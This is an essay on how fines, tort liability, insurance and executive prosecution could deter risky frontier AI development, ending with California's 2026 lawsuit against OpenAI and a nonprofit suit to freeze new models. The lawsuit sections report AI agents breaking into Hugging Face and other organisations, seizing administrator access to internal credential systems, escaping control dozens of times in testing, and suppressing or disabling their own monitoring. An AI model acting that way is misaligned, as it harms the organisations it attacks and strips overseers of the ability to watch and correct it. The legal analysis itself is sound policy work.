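California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with limits of $10 million and $30 million. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

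For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, treating a euro as worth a dollar, the limits work out like this:

| Law | Largest fine for one breach | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | More than about 8% |

Even if California caught every breach, a single $1 million fine would take back only 2% of the gain. To make the breach unprofitable, the state would have to prove more than 50 violations, or more than 500 if it caught only one developer in ten. It might be able to count a long failure as several violations. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the seriousness and duration of the non-compliance.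 Penalties of that size would still be far too small to make the breach unprofitable. SB 53 probably deters developers mainly through the embarrassment of a court finding, which matters more to some companies than to others.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough for the $50 million gain but not for the $5 billion one. Officials would also need a very strong case to impose the maximum. Article 101 requires them to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. None of these factors requires completed harm, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine if it disagrees with the Commission's assessment.

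### Justifying the amount

English judges already base fines for health and safety offences on the harm an offender risked. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, in force since 2016, a judge assesses how culpable the employer was, how badly someone could have been hurt and how likely that was. The judge then looks up a starting point for the fine, which also depends on the company's size. For a large company with very high culpability, the starting point is £4 million if death was highly likely and £1 million if it was unlikely.

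A court hearing an AI case could use this method, but not the figures. A missing safeguard that created a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people would count as a low likelihood of death, just like one that created the same chance of killing one worker. An English judge can increase the fine because more people were exposed, but the guideline's ranges are far too low to reflect a million deaths.

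Officials can base a penalty partly on what the company gained by breaking the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually calculates how much a polluter saved, then adds an amount for the seriousness of the breach. The saving is much easier to prove than the danger. If an AI developer skipped required monitoring, a regulator could estimate what it would have cost in staff and computing, then add an amount based on the severity grade it had already given the failure.

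Taking back the saving isn't enough to deter a developer when most breaches go undetected. In the example, a developer that expected to lose its $50 million saving one time in ten would keep $45 million on average. To deter it fully, the court would have to set the penalty at ten times the saving, and the developer could fairly complain that it was paying for breaches nobody had caught. The court would not need the multiplier for a company that reported its own breach, which is another reason to charge such companies less.

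### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Liability avoids the problem of estimating danger in advance, because a court can wait for the harm and make the company pay for it. But a company can't lose more than it owns, a weakness Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof".

In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion saved $50 million by creating a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, while its expected loss was only $10 million. Liability would outweigh the saving only for a company worth more than $500 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are worth more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit might deter them when it would not deter a smaller developer.

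Even the $500 billion threshold is probably too low. Much of an AI company's value comes from the future profits investors expect, and these would mostly disappear if its model killed thousands of people. Victims would then be collecting from a company worth much less. A large company might also keep its riskiest work in a subsidiary, and courts don't normally make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

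### Extra damages for smaller harms

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when something smaller goes wrong. He argues that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a harm reveals a risk too large for anyone to insure. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require malice or recklessness.

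Suppose a developer's careless containment creates that same 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe each year, an expected harm of $500 million a year. The carelessness also leads to ten small break-ins a year, each costing its victim $2 million. If every victim sues and wins, the court could add $50 million to each award. The developer would then pay $500 million a year for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened.

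This is the most interesting of the liability proposals because it gives victims a reason to sue after a near miss and courts a reason to look closely at it. But somebody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and an estimate ten times higher would make the damages ten times larger. The proposal also works only if the small harm shares causes with the large one. A missing safeguard against biological weapons might lead to no lawsuits until somebody used the model to make such a weapon.

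American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is 25 times the victim's loss. The Court has let judges consider likely harm as well as actual harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and that group includes nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill. A developer could also settle quietly with the victim before any court ruled on punitive damages.

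### Making other developers share the bill

Another proposal would make frontier developers jointly responsible for whatever the company at fault could not pay. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

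With five developers worth $100 billion each, a shared fund could pay at most $500 billion of a $5 trillion loss. The company that left out the safeguard would still lose no more than its own $100 billion, so its expected loss would remain $10 million. But each of the other four would also face an expected loss of $10 million from that company's carelessness, so together they would have a $40 million incentive to make it stop. They might also be good at spotting the problem, since their engineers understand the technology better than most officials do.

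But the developers would need some way to inspect their competitors and some power to act on what they found. Competition authorities would worry that rivals who inspect one another may also agree to slow down or raise prices. The developers could also set safety conditions that suited themselves and kept new companies out. Careful developers would object, with some justification, to paying for a company they could not control. And if all five had the same flaw, none would have much reason to complain about it.

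### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to buy liability insurance. Developers could then pay for risk through their yearly premiums, before any harm occurs. Charging more for weak containment would be close to an act-based sanction, and insurers might also send their own inspectors.

If the insurer charged exactly the expected cost, a 1-in-10,000 risk would add $10 million to the premium for $100 billion of cover. The cover would have to exceed $500 billion for the risk to add more than the $50 million the developer saves. All American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1 trillion of capital. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill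 Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

Insurers would also have trouble setting premiums without data from past catastrophes. Shavell showed in later work that compulsory insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't observe what they do. A developer that paid the same premium with or without the safeguard would save $50 million by leaving it out, and the insurer would pay for the damage. So insurance depends on inspection just as regulation does. Insurance seems more useful for losses in the millions or low billions, such as those from an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, where insurers could eventually use past claims to set premiums.

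### Personal liability for executives

An executive may care more about prison or a ban from the industry than about a fine that shareholders pay. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, who had been fined $250 because his company stored food where rats could get at it. Inspectors had found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse and found them again when they returned months later. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court held that having the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failing to do so was enough to convict him. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill.

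On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General filed a suit over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT and asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to people in the state. The state is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Unlike the Park case, this suit concerns harm that the state says has already happened.

Prosecuting executives risks scapegoating them, since a modern developer has thousands of staff and an executive can't check every test. Executives who fear prosecution might also avoid learning about problems, or stop people from writing them down. A narrower rule could reduce both risks by requiring a named executive to certify every quarter that the company's promised safeguards were running. A prosecutor would have to prove that the certificate was false and that the executive knew it, but wouldn't have to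 estimate the risk of a catastrophe. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts under a 2002 law, and face prison if they knowingly certify false ones.

### Whether liability should come first

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (*Lawfare*, 2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, should play an important but secondary role to regulation. This is partly because developers could not pay for the worst harms, and partly because generalist judges and juries are poorly placed to decide what a frontier developer should have done. Weil disagrees in a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (*Lawfare*, 2024). He thinks regulators know too little to write good rules, while liability lets developers use their own knowledge to decide which precautions are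 worth the cost.

Weil's argument is persuasive for harms that a developer could pay for. For catastrophes, though, it depends almost entirely on the punitive damages he proposes. No court has awarded punitive damages in this form, and to set them a judge would have to make the same estimate that Weil doubts regulators can make. Regulation therefore seems the better main tool, with lawsuits as a supplement. Lawsuits can still produce evidence that a regulator never saw, and they are available where legislators have passed no suitable law. California has now turned to them even though it has an AI safety law.

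### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. Around the end of that month his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office said the subpoena also covered other security incidents and risks connected with OpenAI's models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's questions with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

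Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties he has yet to name. It is the first suit by any state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people.

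The caption of the complaint cites those two laws and not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because California courts let a plaintiff treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But neither claim depends on SB 53, so a court could decide the whole case without interpreting it.

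#### Intrusions, statements and risks

Much of the case concerns things the agents have already done. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists many of the intrusions.

| What the state alleges | What the allegation rests on |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | An actual intrusion |
| Agents caused incidents at RubyGems, a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and took data from Australian government websites | Actual incidents |
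| Agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys | An actual intrusion, inside the company |
| Agents entered the systems of dozens of other organisations, and some reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses | OpenAI's own warnings to those organisations |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI's own count, which may include minor cases |
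| OpenAI misled users and the public about how well it controlled its tests | Its past statements, compared with its conduct |
| Almost any system connected to the internet could be at risk from a future loss of control | Risk |
| The models OpenAI is developing are much more advanced than those on sale, and so need better oversight | Risk |

The state adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of the danger. Scripps News reports that Bonta blames this on the company's lack of transparency. He also cites an OpenAI disclosure from October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That is a failed safeguard, which falls between an intrusion and a risk.

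How OpenAI learned of its loss of control is disputed, and this may matter at trial because it affects how badly the company's monitoring appears to have failed. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says instead that an alert on the company's own network led it to the break-in.

#### What the state wants

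California is asking for an injunction against the unlawful practices and an order to end the nuisance. It wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to give up any profits it made from the misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

At $2,500 per violation, the total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts can also count misleading communications. In a case about surgical mesh, a trial judge counted roughly 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 each and ordered it to pay $344 million, which an appeals court cut to $302 million in 2022. At $2,500 each, the state would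 need 200,000 violations to reach the $500 million in Becker's example. Being able to count communications may be part of the reason for using an old consumer law, since under SB 53 the state would need 500 violations at the maximum rate to reach the same amount.

The injunction could matter more than the money. Reuters reports that Bonta wants the court to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. A judge who granted this could order particular safeguards, require reports on them, and punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. That would give California some of the control over internal testing that SB 53 doesn't provide, but only over OpenAI, and the judge overseeing it would have no specialist staff.

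Courts have some precedent for using public nuisance law to prevent future harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes, but reduced the number of homes covered. The local governments that sued did not have to prove that the paint had poisoned a child in each home, because the purpose was to remove the hazard. But the danger of lead paint to children was well known by then. OpenAI can argue that nobody knows how dangerous its tests are now that it has changed them, and the state will probably cite the past intrusions in response.

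OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. He also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. These steps might persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that the company misled people before July.

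A week after the filing, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported Bonta's comments on the case but no ruling.

### The suit to freeze new models

Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and sought a much more ambitious remedy. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, names the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They also want to stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer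 Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. California's attorney general can sue under this law without having lost anything. But since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and people who fear a future catastrophe haven't yet had such a loss.

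The plaintiffs therefore claim a present loss, saying they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models could cause. This argument has a reasonable chance of establishing their right to sue, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a medical association's diverted staff time as a loss under the same law. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view for federal courts in 2024, holding that an organisation cannot create its own right to sue by spending money to oppose something.

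Even if the plaintiffs' lost staff time gets them into court, it is tiny compared with the order they want, so they would still have to persuade a judge that the next models are dangerous enough to justify freezing five companies. They cite the escapes and break-ins of 2026 and statements by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for instance, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate covers the whole future of AI, and the companies' lawyers will say it doesn't show how much danger one particular model would add, which a judge would need to know before blocking it.

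The suit could also discourage executives from speaking openly about risk, if each honest estimate becomes evidence against the company. Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California law that bars developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. That law would help the plaintiffs if the court accepted that there was a harm.

Some states avoid the problem of showing injury by suing over harm that people say they have already suffered. Florida's suit is about harm to ChatGPT's users, but in September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October over similar harms and want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models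 unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

These states can point to people who have already been harmed, so a court can hear their cases without proof that a catastrophe is likely. But the court could mistake evidence of those harms for evidence of catastrophic risk, much as BP's managers once took falling injury rates as a sign that explosions were less likely. A judge who found that ChatGPT had given a teenager dangerous advice would still not know whether OpenAI could contain its next agent.
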